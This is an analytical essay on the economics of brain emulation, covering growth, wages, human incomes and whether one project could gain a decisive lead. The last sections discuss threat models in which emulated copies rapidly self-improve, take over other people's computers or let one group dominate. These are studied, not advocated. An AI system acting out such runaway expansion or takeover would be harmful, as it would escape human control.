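| Infinite software adds under 1 per cent to output | No. Emulations would do nearly all kinds of work, not one kind |
| Automating production greatly raises growth | Yes, once emulations have good robot bodies |
| An explosion around 2060 | The mechanism does, but the date assumes gradual automation starting from today |
| An explosion within six years of automating software research | Mostly not, because a copied brain is hard to improve by rewriting it |
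| Feedback from designing and making better chips | Yes. Emulated engineers could do both, and cheaper chips mean more engineers |
| One impossible physical task keeps people essential | Only if a human body can do it and no robot body can |

The biggest difference between an AI economy and an emulation economy is how much each can grow by improving its software. An AI company that finds a better algorithm can run more AI researchers on the same chips the next day, and those researchers can look for further improvements. Faithful emulations leave much less room for such improvements, so an emulation economy has to grow mainly by making hardware, which takes longer.

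### Harder ideas

Most of the growth in Hanson's model comes from falling computer prices, which fall only if engineers keep finding improvements. Roodman cites evidence that the returns to research have been declining for a century. Jones and Tonetti assume this decline in their model, where each doubling of the stock of useful ideas takes about eight times as much research as the last.

Tom Davidson explains in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that when ideas get harder to find, steady growth needs an exponentially growing population. Growth can still accelerate if more output also leads to more people. That link broke in rich countries when families became smaller, but emulations would restore it, since their numbers depend on hardware. With Jones and Tonetti's figures, each doubling of the stock of ideas takes eight times as many researchers. Emulations might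 sustain that increase, which humans can't. If the number of emulated researchers doubled every 18 months, the stock of ideas would double every four and a half years, so the growing difficulty of finding ideas would slow growth without ending it.

That calculation assumes that eight researchers do eight times the work of one. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* discusses why they may not, since some research has to wait for other research to finish. Unlike humans, emulations can partly avoid this delay, because one mind running eight times as fast doesn't have to wait for seven colleagues, though it still has to wait for experiments. The first emulations might also run at only about five times human speed.

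### Energy, land and building time

Hanson's equation has no separate term for land, energy or ores. Its diminishing returns partly account for them, because exponents that add up to 0.77 have the same effect as including a fixed input with an exponent of 0.23. But the equation still lets an economy grow forever, using less and less land and energy per unit of output, as long as its other inputs keep growing.

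Slow construction may not be a problem for some time if the economy doubles every 18 months. A power station that takes three years to build would have to suit an economy four times as large as when it was ordered, which is difficult but not absurd. If the economy doubled every month, even a station that took one year to build would have to suit an economy 4,096 times as large. Investors would have to give up on anything slow to build, so growth that fast would require power sources and factories that can be built in weeks.

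The economy would also reach physical limits quickly. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth intercepts about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grew as fast as output, it would roughly reach that level after thirteen doublings, which would take 13 months at one doubling a month but nearly 20 years at Hanson's 18 months per doubling. His IEEE Spectrum article suggests that the economy might grow a million-fold within two years of starting to double annually. To do that on all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, it would have to use less than a hundredth as much energy per unit of output as today.

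## What would happen to wages and human incomes

In the model behind Hanson's 18-month doubling time, the number of workers grows even faster than total output, so output per worker falls. Pay per worker falls with it, roughly as fast as computers get cheaper.

### Pay follows the price of computers

Let P be the price of a computer, whether it does ordinary computing or runs an emulation, and let r be the interest rate. An investor who buys one gives up rP a year in interest. She also loses about pP, because prices fall at rate p and next year anyone can buy the same machine for less. She therefore buys only if the computer earns at least

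W = (r + p)P

a year. If it runs an emulation, those earnings are the emulation's wage. When wages are above W, investors order more emulated workers, and the extra competition brings wages down. When wages are below W, investors buy ordinary computers instead. A human who does the same work as well as an emulation gets the same pay.

Hanson concludes that wages must then fall with P unless interest rates rise very rapidly. Suppose the hardware for one worker costs $100,000 (an invented price) and the interest rate is 5 per cent. If computer prices halve every two years, p is 0.347 and the worker earns about $39,700 a year. Ten years later, the hardware costs $3,125 and the worker earns about $1,240 a year.

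Interest rates would probably rise when growth sped up, but this would raise wages only once. If the interest rate r went from 5 to 50 per cent, wages would roughly double at any given price P, but a little over two years of falling prices would cancel the gain.

Emulations as a group earn more over time, even though each one earns less. In the model, human and machine workers together always receive the same fraction α of output, so total pay grows with output. With output doubling every 18 months and pay per worker halving every two years, the number of workers has to double about every ten months.

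The forecast depends on computers continuing to get cheaper. If computer prices halved every five years, pay would too. If prices stopped falling, pay would settle at rP plus the cost of power and upkeep, which the model leaves out.

### Why pay would rise first

Machines have mostly raised wages so far. To account for this, Hanson uses a second model, which ranks all jobs from the one where computers have the greatest advantage to the one where humans do. Computers do every job up to a border b, between 0 and 1, and humans do the rest. The border moves up as computers get cheaper. Each job makes the others more valuable, so cheaper computers raise pay in the jobs humans still do.

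Human pay is proportional to (1 − b) × Y/H, where 1 − b is the fraction of jobs left to humans and Y/H is output per person. When machines go from doing 10 per cent of jobs to 12, the human share falls from 90 per cent to 88, and a small rise in output per person is enough to keep pay level. When they go from 90 per cent to 92, the human share falls from 10 per cent to 8, and output per person has to rise by a quarter to keep pay level.

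The change could be quick. Hanson assumes that the human advantage is three times as large in the job three-quarters of the way along the line as in the job a quarter of the way along. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 per cent a year, machines go from doing a quarter of all jobs to doing three-quarters in four years. By the formula above, human pay falls by about a quarter over those four years, even though output per person more than doubles.

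Human pay also equals v(r + p)P, where v is the number of computers needed to match one human in the border job. As the border shifts, people move to jobs they are better at, so v rises while P falls. Pay can rise forever only if v has no upper limit, and nobody knows whether it has one under ordinary automation. Emulation would set a limit, because an emulation with a good enough body could do any job its original could. No human worker would then be worth more than the hardware for one equally able emulation.

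### Pay can collapse while income rises

People who say that wages would collapse may be making any of three separate claims: that emulations would earn only enough to pay for their hardware, that human pay would fall below what a human needs to live, or that human incomes would fall.

Emulations earn only their costs if rival suppliers can make as many copies as they like, as in the contract-lawyer example.

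Whether a human can live on the same pay depends on how cheap the hardware gets. In the $100,000 example, pay falls below $5,000 a year after about six years. But if running an emulation always cost more than feeding and housing a person, competition from emulations would never push human pay below subsistence. Emulations are still far from being cheaper than a person. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the 2026 memo on emulation costs, puts the price of running one at $40,000 an hour.

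Income depends on who owns capital. Hanson notes that income per person could rise rapidly if humans kept a constant fraction of all capital, including the loans that emulations repay from their wages. Suppose Ana and Ben each earn $40,000 a year, and Ana also owns $50,000 of shares in the whole economy. She spends 4 per cent of their value each year and reinvests the rest of the return, so her holding grows as fast as the economy. At the rates in Hanson's main example, their yearly incomes would be:

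| Years after emulations become competitive | Ben, wages only | Ana, wages and shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40,000 | $42,000 |
| 3 | $14,100 | $22,100 |
| 6 | $5,000 | $37,000 |
| 9 | $1,800 | $130,000 |

Ana ends up rich, but her income nearly halves first, and she might have to sell shares to get through those years. If she sold most of them in year three, she would end up much like Ben. The example also assumes that others respect her property and that her rent doesn't rise with the economy.

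Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018) point out in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* that most regular wage earners in the United States live from one pay cheque to the next, so their model has workers who own nothing and capitalists who save. In every version of the model, automation raises average income by 30 to 240 per cent in the long run and makes inequality much worse.

In the main version of Berg and colleagues' model, wages fall first and rise later, the opposite of Hanson's order, and the recovery can take generations. The order differs because the models make different assumptions about technology. Berg and colleagues study a single improvement in robots, after which investors gradually build more factories and other ordinary capital, making human labour more valuable again. In Hanson's model computers keep getting cheaper, so wages never recover.

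Governments could also give people like Ben an income. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell (2025) guesses that after full automation most people will live on investments or redistribution. He thinks redistribution might even increase, because one reason for tolerating inequality today is that heavy taxes can discourage productive people from working, and taxes wouldn't discourage robots. The obstacle is that the people paying the tax would be the owners of AI companies, who could gain overwhelming political power, as Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) warn in *Discussion*.

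### Comparative advantage and the horses

Economists often answer fears about automation with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a human can draft one contract or make four repairs in an hour, while an emulation can draft ten contracts or make eight repairs. For each repair, the emulation gives up 1.25 contracts it could have drafted, while the human gives up only a quarter of a contract. If there are only a few emulations, they should draft contracts and pay humans to do repairs.

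Comparative advantage guarantees that a human has something to sell, but it doesn't set a minimum price. Suppose an emulation can do eight repairs an hour and a human can do four. If the hardware for another emulation costs $1 an hour, anyone can get eight repairs for $1, so a repair can't sell for much more than 12.5 cents. The human then earns about 50 cents an hour. If she needs $2 an hour to live, she could starve even though she gains from every trade.

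The textbook example of comparative advantage assumes a fixed number of workers on each side, but emulations could be copied. Even with fixed numbers, the two sides don't always both specialise. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, notes that when one of two trading countries is much larger, the larger country makes both goods, and its costs determine their relative price. Likewise, the costs of a large population of emulations would determine the relative price of human labour.

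Horses are the usual example of what can go wrong. Hanson repeats a comparison from the 1980s in which technology first made horses more useful by giving them carriages to pull, and later replaced them with cars. Once a horse's work was worth less than its feed, owners stopped breeding replacements.

Unlike horses, people can own the machines, learn new trades and use new tools, and they spend some of their money on one another. Optimists about AI add that machines and people have different strengths, so each still has work that the other does comparatively badly. That argument is reasonable for today's AI, which can be brilliant at mathematics and poor at judging research. It is much weaker for emulations. As copies of human minds, they would have human strengths and weaknesses, which would make them closer substitutes for human workers than cars were for horses.

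### Work that customers want a human to do

Some customers may insist on being served by a biological human, which Hanson suggests could carry status. If such services keep a weight of 5 per cent in his growth equation, human wages eventually rise as fast as output per person.

Human wages would still fall at first. Before emulations, labour has a weight of 25 per cent, and human workers receive all of its pay. Afterwards, the emulations' falling wage pulls human pay down until human-only services can employ everyone at a higher wage. If output doubled every 27 months from the start, human pay would fall for about two and a half years, to roughly 40 per cent of its old level, and take about three more years to recover. After that, people would get steadily richer from wages alone.

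The outcome then depends on whether the 5 per cent lasts. Thompson and colleagues argue that a machine that ran faster than any human would not replace professional athletes, for example, because spectators care about human struggle and achievement. Restrepo is more sceptical about jobs that produce something people badly need. He asks whether parents would refuse a sick child the best available treatment because the doctor was a machine.

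In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) call work that society keeps for humans "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They doubt that all of these jobs would stay human. Human judges might be hard to defend if machines were clearly fairer, and a robot priest could pass as human by making a few deliberate mistakes.

Emulations would leave even fewer jobs protected by a preference for human workers. An emulated priest would remember her ordination and could sincerely say that she had once been human. For humans to keep such jobs, customers would have to care whether a worker is biological, including the emulations, who might do much of the spending.

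A government could also reserve jobs for humans by law. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, a planner who wants the fastest possible wage growth starts to hold back automation after about 14 years, and wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The policy reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy produces a tiny fraction of what it could have.

### A collapse before machines can do everything

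Wages could collapse while some tasks still need a human. In Korinek and Suh's model, production needs every task, and a growing fraction Φ of tasks can be done by either capital or people. Measure capital so that one unit does as much work as one person. People then lose their scarcity value when

Φ = K / (K + L)

If there are ten units of capital for each worker, everyone's pay falls to what a machine earns once machines can do more than ten-elevenths of all tasks, or 91 per cent. At that threshold, people make up one-eleventh of the combined workforce of people and machines, and human-only tasks make up one-eleventh of the work. If machines can do any more, there are more people than the human-only tasks need, and the surplus has to compete with machines. Most of the fall in pay comes earlier. In Korinek and Suh's example, pay starts to plunge when machines can do about 83 per cent of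 tasks and loses about 85 per cent of its value.

More capital raises the threshold, so the model describes a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of it:

| Scenario | How fast machines take over tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year | They rise nearly as fast as output, which grows about 2 per cent a year |
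| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within five years | They collapse after about three years |
| A burst of automation, then a slow tail | Many tasks quickly, but never all | They collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

Emulation is closest to the aggressive scenario, because an emulation could do nearly every task as soon as it had a good body. The need to build hardware would soften the fall in wages. In an extension of the model where newly automated tasks need specialised machines, wages fall gradually as investors build those machines. Wages later recover as people move to tasks that machines still can't do, but emulations would leave few such tasks.

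Other extensions of the model change the outcome. If land or minerals have a weight of 10 per cent in production, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. If machines also automate research, wages can rise explosively along with output. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what wages depend on than for forecasting them.

### Must full automation lower wages?

Trammell argues that economic theory alone can't determine how full automation would affect wages. In almost any model, full automation raises output and reduces the fraction of it paid as wages. Wages are the product of the two, so they could rise or fall.

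He compares introducing robots to increasing the human population. If twice as many people have twice as much capital, and nothing else is scarce, each person produces as much as before and wages don't change. Automation could even raise wages if a robot takes a lot of capital to build compared with the tools that make a worker productive, because most of the extra investment would then go into tools.

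Wages fall if robots are perfect substitutes for people and there are diminishing returns, meaning that doubling both labour and capital less than doubles output. The world gets crowded, leaving less land and fewer natural resources for each worker. Wages can also fall without crowding if capital that replaces people improves faster than capital that helps them, because investors would move their money out of tools for human workers and into robots.

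Hanson's model assumes both strongly diminishing returns and computers that get cheaper while factories and roads do not. His wage forecast therefore depends on these assumptions, and the ability to copy workers would not be enough to produce it. The assumption about computers fits past experience. The assumption about diminishing returns is harder to defend for today's economy because, as Trammell points out, natural resources account for only a small share of current income. It becomes more plausible after the economy has doubled many times on the same planet.

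Trammell also criticises Korinek and Suh's estimate of how low wages would settle. They start from a formula that fits today's economy and raise one parameter until capital can fully replace labour, while holding another fixed. Nothing justifies fixing the second parameter, and a different choice could give almost any wage. Trammell says Korinek confirmed this in discussion. The criticism casts more doubt on the size of the wage collapse in their scenarios than on the idea that people can lose their scarcity value before automation is complete.

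### What a costly emulation would do to pay

Restrepo ties pay directly to computing. He assumes that machines can eventually do all work, though some of it may take so much computing that people go on doing it. A worker then earns at most the value of the computing needed to replace her:

maximum pay = value of a unit of computing × units needed to do her work

If 100 chips can do a person's work, that person can't earn more than it costs to rent them, because an employer would rent the chips instead. The person may earn much less if many other people can do the same work.

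If emulation were the only way to replace a senior knowledge worker, and an emulation cost $40,000 an hour to run, her pay could rise far above its current level before replacing her saved money. The first emulations could therefore exist for years without lowering anyone's wages. As running costs fell, emulations would put downward pressure on the highest wages first.

The cost of the cheapest replacement limits a worker's pay, and that replacement is likely to be an AI, which costs far less to run than an emulation. Where an AI can do a person's whole job, it limits her pay long before an emulation could.

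*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that pay for work whose results are easy to measure will fall towards the cost of computing, while pay for work that can't be measured will rise with output. Workers in the second group could lose this advantage if someone finds a way to measure their work. Emulation would also threaten it, because developers need some measure of good judgement to train an AI to have it, but could copy the brain of a person with good judgement without measuring it.

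Limited computing also protects human jobs. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* finds that while computing is scarce, people keep the tasks that would take too much of it to automate, even when machines could do them.

Restrepo expects wages eventually to level off above zero while computing keeps expanding, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. This is milder than Hanson's forecast because each extra chip in Restrepo's model adds the same amount to output, whereas each extra worker in Hanson's adds less than the last. Restrepo's end point is also far away. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. Even at the lowest estimate for a brain, computing would have to grow 8,000-fold to match eight billion brains.

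Restrepo also argues that total wages end up higher than they were before machines could do any work. Otherwise, workers could set up a zone without AI and earn what people used to earn. The argument works only if computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. A real zone would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the machine economy for them. Restrepo accepts this exception but expects AI to make such resources more plentiful.

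Thompson and colleagues think a benefit to workers is "much less assured". They point out that the comparison starts from a world with no automation, while today's workers already benefit from machines. Full automation could leave them worse off than they are now but still better off than people without machines. Total wages can also rise while many individuals lose. In Restrepo's model, workers whose jobs are suddenly automated can take a sharp pay cut, even as people whose skills are still scarce earn more than ever.

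### What payroll data show so far

The best current evidence on AI and jobs comes from the United States, where Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, total employment at the firms in the data rose by about 6 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent in the 20 per cent of jobs most exposed to AI.

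Young workers did worse. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15 per cent a year earlier. This was mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in those where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

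This pattern looks like the early part of Hanson's job-by-job model, in which machines replace people in some jobs and help them in others. But the data don't establish that AI caused it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that the gap shrinks when they account for education and is smaller in national surveys.

Base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares, has hardly adjusted. Restrepo's and Hanson's models imply that once a machine can do a whole job, pay for that job should start to follow the machine's cost. There is no sign of that yet, possibly because AI still does only part of most jobs, or because employers find it easier to stop hiring than to cut wages.

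Even years of healthy wages would be weak evidence about the effects of full replacement. In Hanson's model, human pay rises while machines take over the early jobs and falls only when few jobs are left, so current payroll data are roughly consistent with both a later collapse and lasting gains. A better test would be to check whether people still working in an occupation that machines had completely taken over earned more than the machines cost.

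## Whether one group could take the lead suddenly

Competition pushes wages down to the cost of hardware only if several suppliers sell copies. A project with the only working emulation could charge almost as much as a human worker earns, or keep the copies for its own use. If everyone gained the technology at about the same time, the competition and unemployment that worry Bostrom and Hughes would follow. A sudden lead would instead give one company or government enormous power that nobody else could check.

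Hanson, Shulman and Yudkowsky argued about this on the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and a transcript of a 2011 in-person debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky.

### Dozens of projects and a one-year lead

Hanson's post "Emulations Go Foom" says that a trillion-dollar emulation project with a 1 per cent chance of success might be worthwhile for society, but he doubts that anyone who controls that much money would believe in it. Once an attempt costs less than a billion dollars, he expects dozens of groups to try. Most would fail within a decade, because few investors tolerate losses for longer, and the others would learn from their mistakes. Eventually one project would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative.

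The leading group's success would attract enormous investment to its rivals. Hanson can't think of many ways to emulate a brain, so he expects most rivals to be able to copy the winning method without starting again. He doubts the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

The leader would then try to make its emulation cheaper. Hanson expects engineers to cut the cost by several orders of magnitude fairly easily before further savings get hard. Sales would begin once an emulation, adjusted for speed, cost much less than the wage in some profession whose members were available to scan. Regulators and customers might need months or years to accept the product. By then a different project might have the cheapest emulations. Hanson accepts that a leading nation could dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but he doesn't think it could take over.

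His argument relies heavily on innovations leaking to rivals. He thinks humans left other animals so far behind because animals couldn't copy human innovations. Farmers and factory owners could copy one another, so the pioneers had much smaller leads. Shulman replied in a comment on the post that companies often keep technical secrets for at least a few months, and that armies have kept some for much longer when the people involved supported the aim. In the 2011 debate, Hanson pointed out that software companies move to Silicon Valley knowing that some of their secrets will escape, because they learn their neighbours' secrets in return. A lead of a few months matters more the faster the leader can improve.

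### Engineers who copy themselves

*Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (Shulman, 2008) starts from the point where Hanson's project is ready to sell emulations. An emulation can now earn more than it costs to run, and the project no longer has to recruit experts. It can take an emulation of one of its own engineers, run her at high speed until she has learned the skills she lacks, and then copy her many times. Hardware then limits progress, rather than the supply of experts.

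Shulman suggests several ways to get the hardware:

- A government could hand over a large fraction of its country's server farms. He thinks governments would seize the technology as soon as they learned of it.
- A secretive company could sell music, games and books online without revealing who made them. The emulations' files would never leave its own machines.
- It could anonymously approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives, and prove what it had by instantly returning original writing on any subject they chose.

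The last two ideas are weaker now because AI models can write such text for a few cents, so the text would prove nothing and probably earn little. The government route doesn't have this problem.

Hanson called Shulman's argument "a basic economic confusion". His objection was about opportunity cost, which here is the income a project gives up by using a worker itself instead of hiring her out. In an invented example, the project can run an emulated engineer for $10 an hour, and rivals would pay $100 an hour to hire her. Each hour she spends on the project's own research costs it $100 in lost sales, the same amount a rival would pay for that hour. The project is richer, but other rich groups can pay for research too. The economist James Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow the money.

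The objection holds only if the project can sell every available hour at $100. If customers take a year or two to accept emulations, as Hanson thinks they might, many of those hours will have no buyer. Using them for in-house research then costs about $10 an hour, while rivals still pay human engineers $100. Slow adoption would therefore increase the leader's advantage in research. Shulman also pointed out that by selling early, the project could lose its monopoly on the design, which would be worth much more after further improvement.

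### How fast could the copies improve themselves?

Shulman's model has three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that people and copies have spent on improving emulation. The project's hardware is h, and e is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Knowledge grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s)

because h × e is the number of researchers at work. More knowledge makes emulations cheaper to run, so e rises with s. *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* doesn't specify how steeply, and one reader asked for someone to explain the idea with equations.

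A simple way to do this is to let e rise in proportion to s^b, where b is a constant. Let s₀ be the knowledge at the start, and let T be the time the copies would need, at their starting pace, to do as much research as everyone had done before them. There are three cases:

- If b is 1, growth is exponential, with s = s₀ × exp(t/T). Ten times the hardware makes T a tenth as long, so knowledge grows at ten times the rate.
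- If b is below 1, growth is slower than exponential and each doubling takes longer than the last. When b is 0.5, s = s₀ × (1 + t/2T)².
- If b is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last and s becomes infinite at time T/(b − 1). When b is 1.5, this happens after 2T.

Suppose 2,000 engineers had worked for ten years, a total of 20,000 researcher-years, before emulations became useful. With enough hardware to run 20,000 emulated engineers, T would be one year. With enough for 200,000, it would be about five weeks. The table shows how much more efficient the leader's emulations could become during a one-year lead.

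| b | First three doublings of knowledge, with 20,000 engineers | Efficiency gain in a year, 20,000 engineers | Efficiency gain in a year, 200,000 engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 14 and 20 months | 1.5-fold | 6-fold |
| 1 | 8 months each | 2.7-fold | 22,000-fold |
| 1.5 | 7, 5 and 3.5 months | 8-fold | Infinite after ten weeks |

No real emulation will become infinitely efficient. If Hanson is right about the easy savings, b starts high and then falls, so the leader would improve very quickly for a while and then slow down. Rivals could find the same savings later, but having emulations a thousand times cheaper than anyone else's, even for a few months, could make the lead permanent.

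Shulman writes that steady doubling would require a different function e for each amount of hardware, and that ten times as much hardware would produce an immediate explosion. This is wrong if taken literally, because in his equation extra hardware speeds up growth but can't turn one of the three cases into another. The table shows why the claim is still roughly right in practice when b is 1, but when b is 0.5, even 200,000 engineers achieve only a sixfold gain.

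The hardware also has to be affordable. If an emulation costs $200 an hour and works 2,000 hours a year, 20,000 of them cost $8 billion a year and 200,000 cost $80 billion. Shulman expected a government to be able to run "many millions" as soon as emulations cost less than well-paid people, but at $200 an hour, one million would cost $400 billion a year. The explosion he describes therefore requires emulations that are far cheaper than human workers, or a lot of spare computing.

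The equation also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), which summarises a talk Sandberg gave with Shulman, doubts this, saying that 10,000 people working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 working for ten. If research grew only with the square root of the number of researchers, ten times the hardware would speed it up by a factor of about 3.2, and growth would become infinite only if b were above 2.

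### Measuring the returns to research

Researchers could in principle estimate b before anyone builds a human emulation. They could choose a fixed test, such as reproducing a particular set of fly experiments, and record how much computing the best model needs to pass it as total research effort grows. If each doubling of effort cuts the computing by half, b is 1. A cut of about 30 per cent would mean b is 0.5, and a cut of about 65 per cent would mean b is 1.5.

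Few people work on emulation, so there is little effort to measure yet. A trend found in fly models also might not hold for human brains, or might change after the easy efficiency gains have been made.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, also wants each side to state its assumptions about the returns to thinking precisely enough that historical evidence could refute them. He illustrates how much the exact number can matter with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew enough physics to calculate this in advance,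 but nobody can yet do the same for minds that improve themselves.

The closest estimates are for AI. Forethought gives even odds that better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating, which in effect means even odds that a similar exponent is above 1. A faithful emulation probably leaves less room for gains from better software. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the philosophical case for rapid AI self-improvement rests on growth assumptions with too little support. His criticism applies to anyone who simply assumes that b is above 1, but it doesn't show that b is lower.

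### Hanson's concession

In the 2011 debate, Hanson conceded that emulation was one concrete scenario that fitted many of Yudkowsky's concerns. An emulation that almost works is useless, but one that works is as capable as the person it copies, and its owner can make many more. He compared this to a signal from aliens, which is noise until somebody finds the code and then yields many technical secrets. Hanson agreed when Yudkowsky described this as a "very sharp threshold" in how well emulations run as the technology improves.

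Hanson added the condition that computing had to be cheap when the threshold was reached. He seems to have thought this fairly unlikely, although the transcript is ambiguous at that point.

Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* quotes the exchange and asks whether a common argument for gradual progress, that people make a bad version of something before a good one, applies here too. People probably will make bad emulations first. Fly models already reproduce some reflexes but can't learn, and researchers would test mice before people. But an emulated fly couldn't do paid work, and neither could a human copy that stopped making sense after half a minute. The science could therefore improve steadily while its value to employers jumped. High running costs would soften that jump, because the first working emulation would have few customers at $8,000 an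 hour.

Hanson still didn't think the threshold would let one team take over the market. If every team's emulations ran 20 times faster than humans and cost the same for the same work, the economy would grow faster without favouring any team. Yudkowsky recalled an analysis by Shulman in which a team whose emulations ran just 10 per cent faster would soon win every customer. He then cited contrary evidence from a study he attributed to McKinsey, which found that some factories were five times as productive as others and that the inefficient ones took ten years to close. Yudkowsky conceded the point for real markets, which he called inefficient. The study is good evidence that a small advantage won't quickly bankrupt competitors, but it has little bearing on a project that keeps its emulations for research.

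### Why the last missing piece matters

If hardware is the last thing to become good enough, the first emulation will need the biggest computer its makers can afford. That will leave little capacity for more copies or faster ones, so their number can grow only as quickly as hardware improves. If hardware keeps improving while researchers are still solving another problem, they can run many fast copies as soon as they succeed. *Why early singularities are softer* calls this spare capacity a "hardware overhang". The argument is mainly about AI, but Sandberg says it applies to emulations too.

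In "Billion Dollar Bots", Miller describes the scenario where hardware is scarce. A group with $300 million rents $3 billion worth of computers for a thousand hours. Its emulation might need ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. People would then have years to prepare for cheaper emulations and agree on rules, but Miller fears that governments would use the time to start an arms race. The United States and China might both prefer a slow, careful race, yet each would gain by hurrying, whatever the other did.

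Hanson expects a surprise if cell models are the last technology to be ready. The surprise would be most dangerous with an overhang, because a single laboratory might succeed when scans already existed and chips were cheap. If scanning comes last instead, he expects a large consortium to form and pay for the final scan once it is cheap enough.

### A hundred thousand simulated futures

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 scenarios to estimate whether computing, scanning or neuroscience would be the last technology ready for emulation. Each scenario uses randomly drawn values for the level of detail an emulation needs, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, the future path of computer prices, and the dates when scanning and neuroscience will be ready. In each scenario, emulation arrives once all three technologies are ready.

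| Assumption about computing | Median arrival, if it arrives | Hardware last | Neuroscience last | Scanning last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 2064 | 56% | 35% | 8% |
| Older data on computer prices | 2059 | 32% | 51% | 17% |
| Steady exponential progress | 2115 | Usually | Rarely | Rarely |

Hardware never becomes good enough in 20 per cent of the main scenarios and 51 per cent of those using the older data. Sandberg says the dates largely reflect his own guesses, and the order of the technologies depends on which computing data he uses.

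He also calculated how many emulations $1 million of hardware could run when emulation first becomes possible. One emulation per $1 million would be roughly competitive with a human worker. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, $1 million of it could run between 0.001 and 1 emulations. If scanning or neuroscience is last, the number is often in the hundreds, and it reaches billions in a sizeable minority of scenarios.

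The largest numbers aren't believable, because they depend on computer prices falling extraordinarily far. The top of Sandberg's 90 per cent range for 2100 is 3 × 10⁴⁶ million instructions a second per dollar. A footnote in the same paper puts one physical limit on computing at about 10⁵⁰ bits a second per kilogram. Even if each instruction handled only one bit, a dollar would have to buy 300 kilograms of computer running at that limit.

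Current cost estimates suggest a much smaller overhang. If one emulation needs 20,000 of today's AI chips, at an assumed $25,000 each, its hardware costs $500 million. A project with Sandberg's largest budget could already buy that, so hardware is no longer what prevents a first emulation. If prices halve every 2 to 2.5 years until 2047, $1 million will then buy enough hardware for roughly one to three emulations. That could start a profitable industry, but one with far fewer than billions of copies. Distillation might reduce the hardware needed by another factor of a thousand or so, and this uncertainty affects the size of the overhang more than a few years' difference in the arrival date.

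Sandberg probably also underestimated the chance that scanning will be the last technology to be ready. His model treats scanning as an engineering project that takes about a decade once serious work starts, and leaves out its cost. Schons estimates that a human connectome would cost $100 billion, a hundred times the largest computing budget in the model. Scanning and neuron models now look further behind than chips, which makes a sudden start more likely than the main version of his model implies.

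### Stolen processors and open research

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), the computer scientist Peter Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. For this reason, Sandberg had suggested in 2010 that people could speed up scanning and neuroscience. The advice is weaker now that enough hardware for one emulation exists, but an early start would still mean fewer and slower copies.

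They also think, less confidently, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, because there could then be more emulations at the start. If thousands of people had stored scans when the cell models worked, the first emulations would have many different values and loyalties. Hanson's worry about this order of events seems stronger while a scan costs billions of dollars, since nobody would store many scans at that price.

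Much of the danger depends on computer security. A thief who copies an emulation's file gets a trained worker without paying for the scan or the training, and the original owner may not notice. The thief still needs processor time to run the copy. Eckersley and Sandberg argue that emulation is comparatively safe if owners can protect their processor time, and more likely to destabilise relations between countries if that time is easy to steal.

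In his equation, Shulman holds h, the hardware available to a project, fixed in the short run because the project must buy hardware or persuade someone to provide it. If emulated hackers could take over other people's computers, h would grow with the number of hackers, and each new machine could run more of them. The number of hackers could then grow exponentially, even if emulations became no more efficient, until they ran out of machines to break into.

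Theft would also make war more likely. In 2008 Shulman argued that countries able to disarm all their rivals safely would tend to do so, and that resolving such an arms race would require treaties with inspections or trust in whoever was ahead. Hanson answered that emulation was "nothing like nukes", because people would adopt it for the same reason as any other technology that lowers costs. His comparison is more convincing if a country can't quickly lose its computers, and the workers running on them, to a foreign attack.

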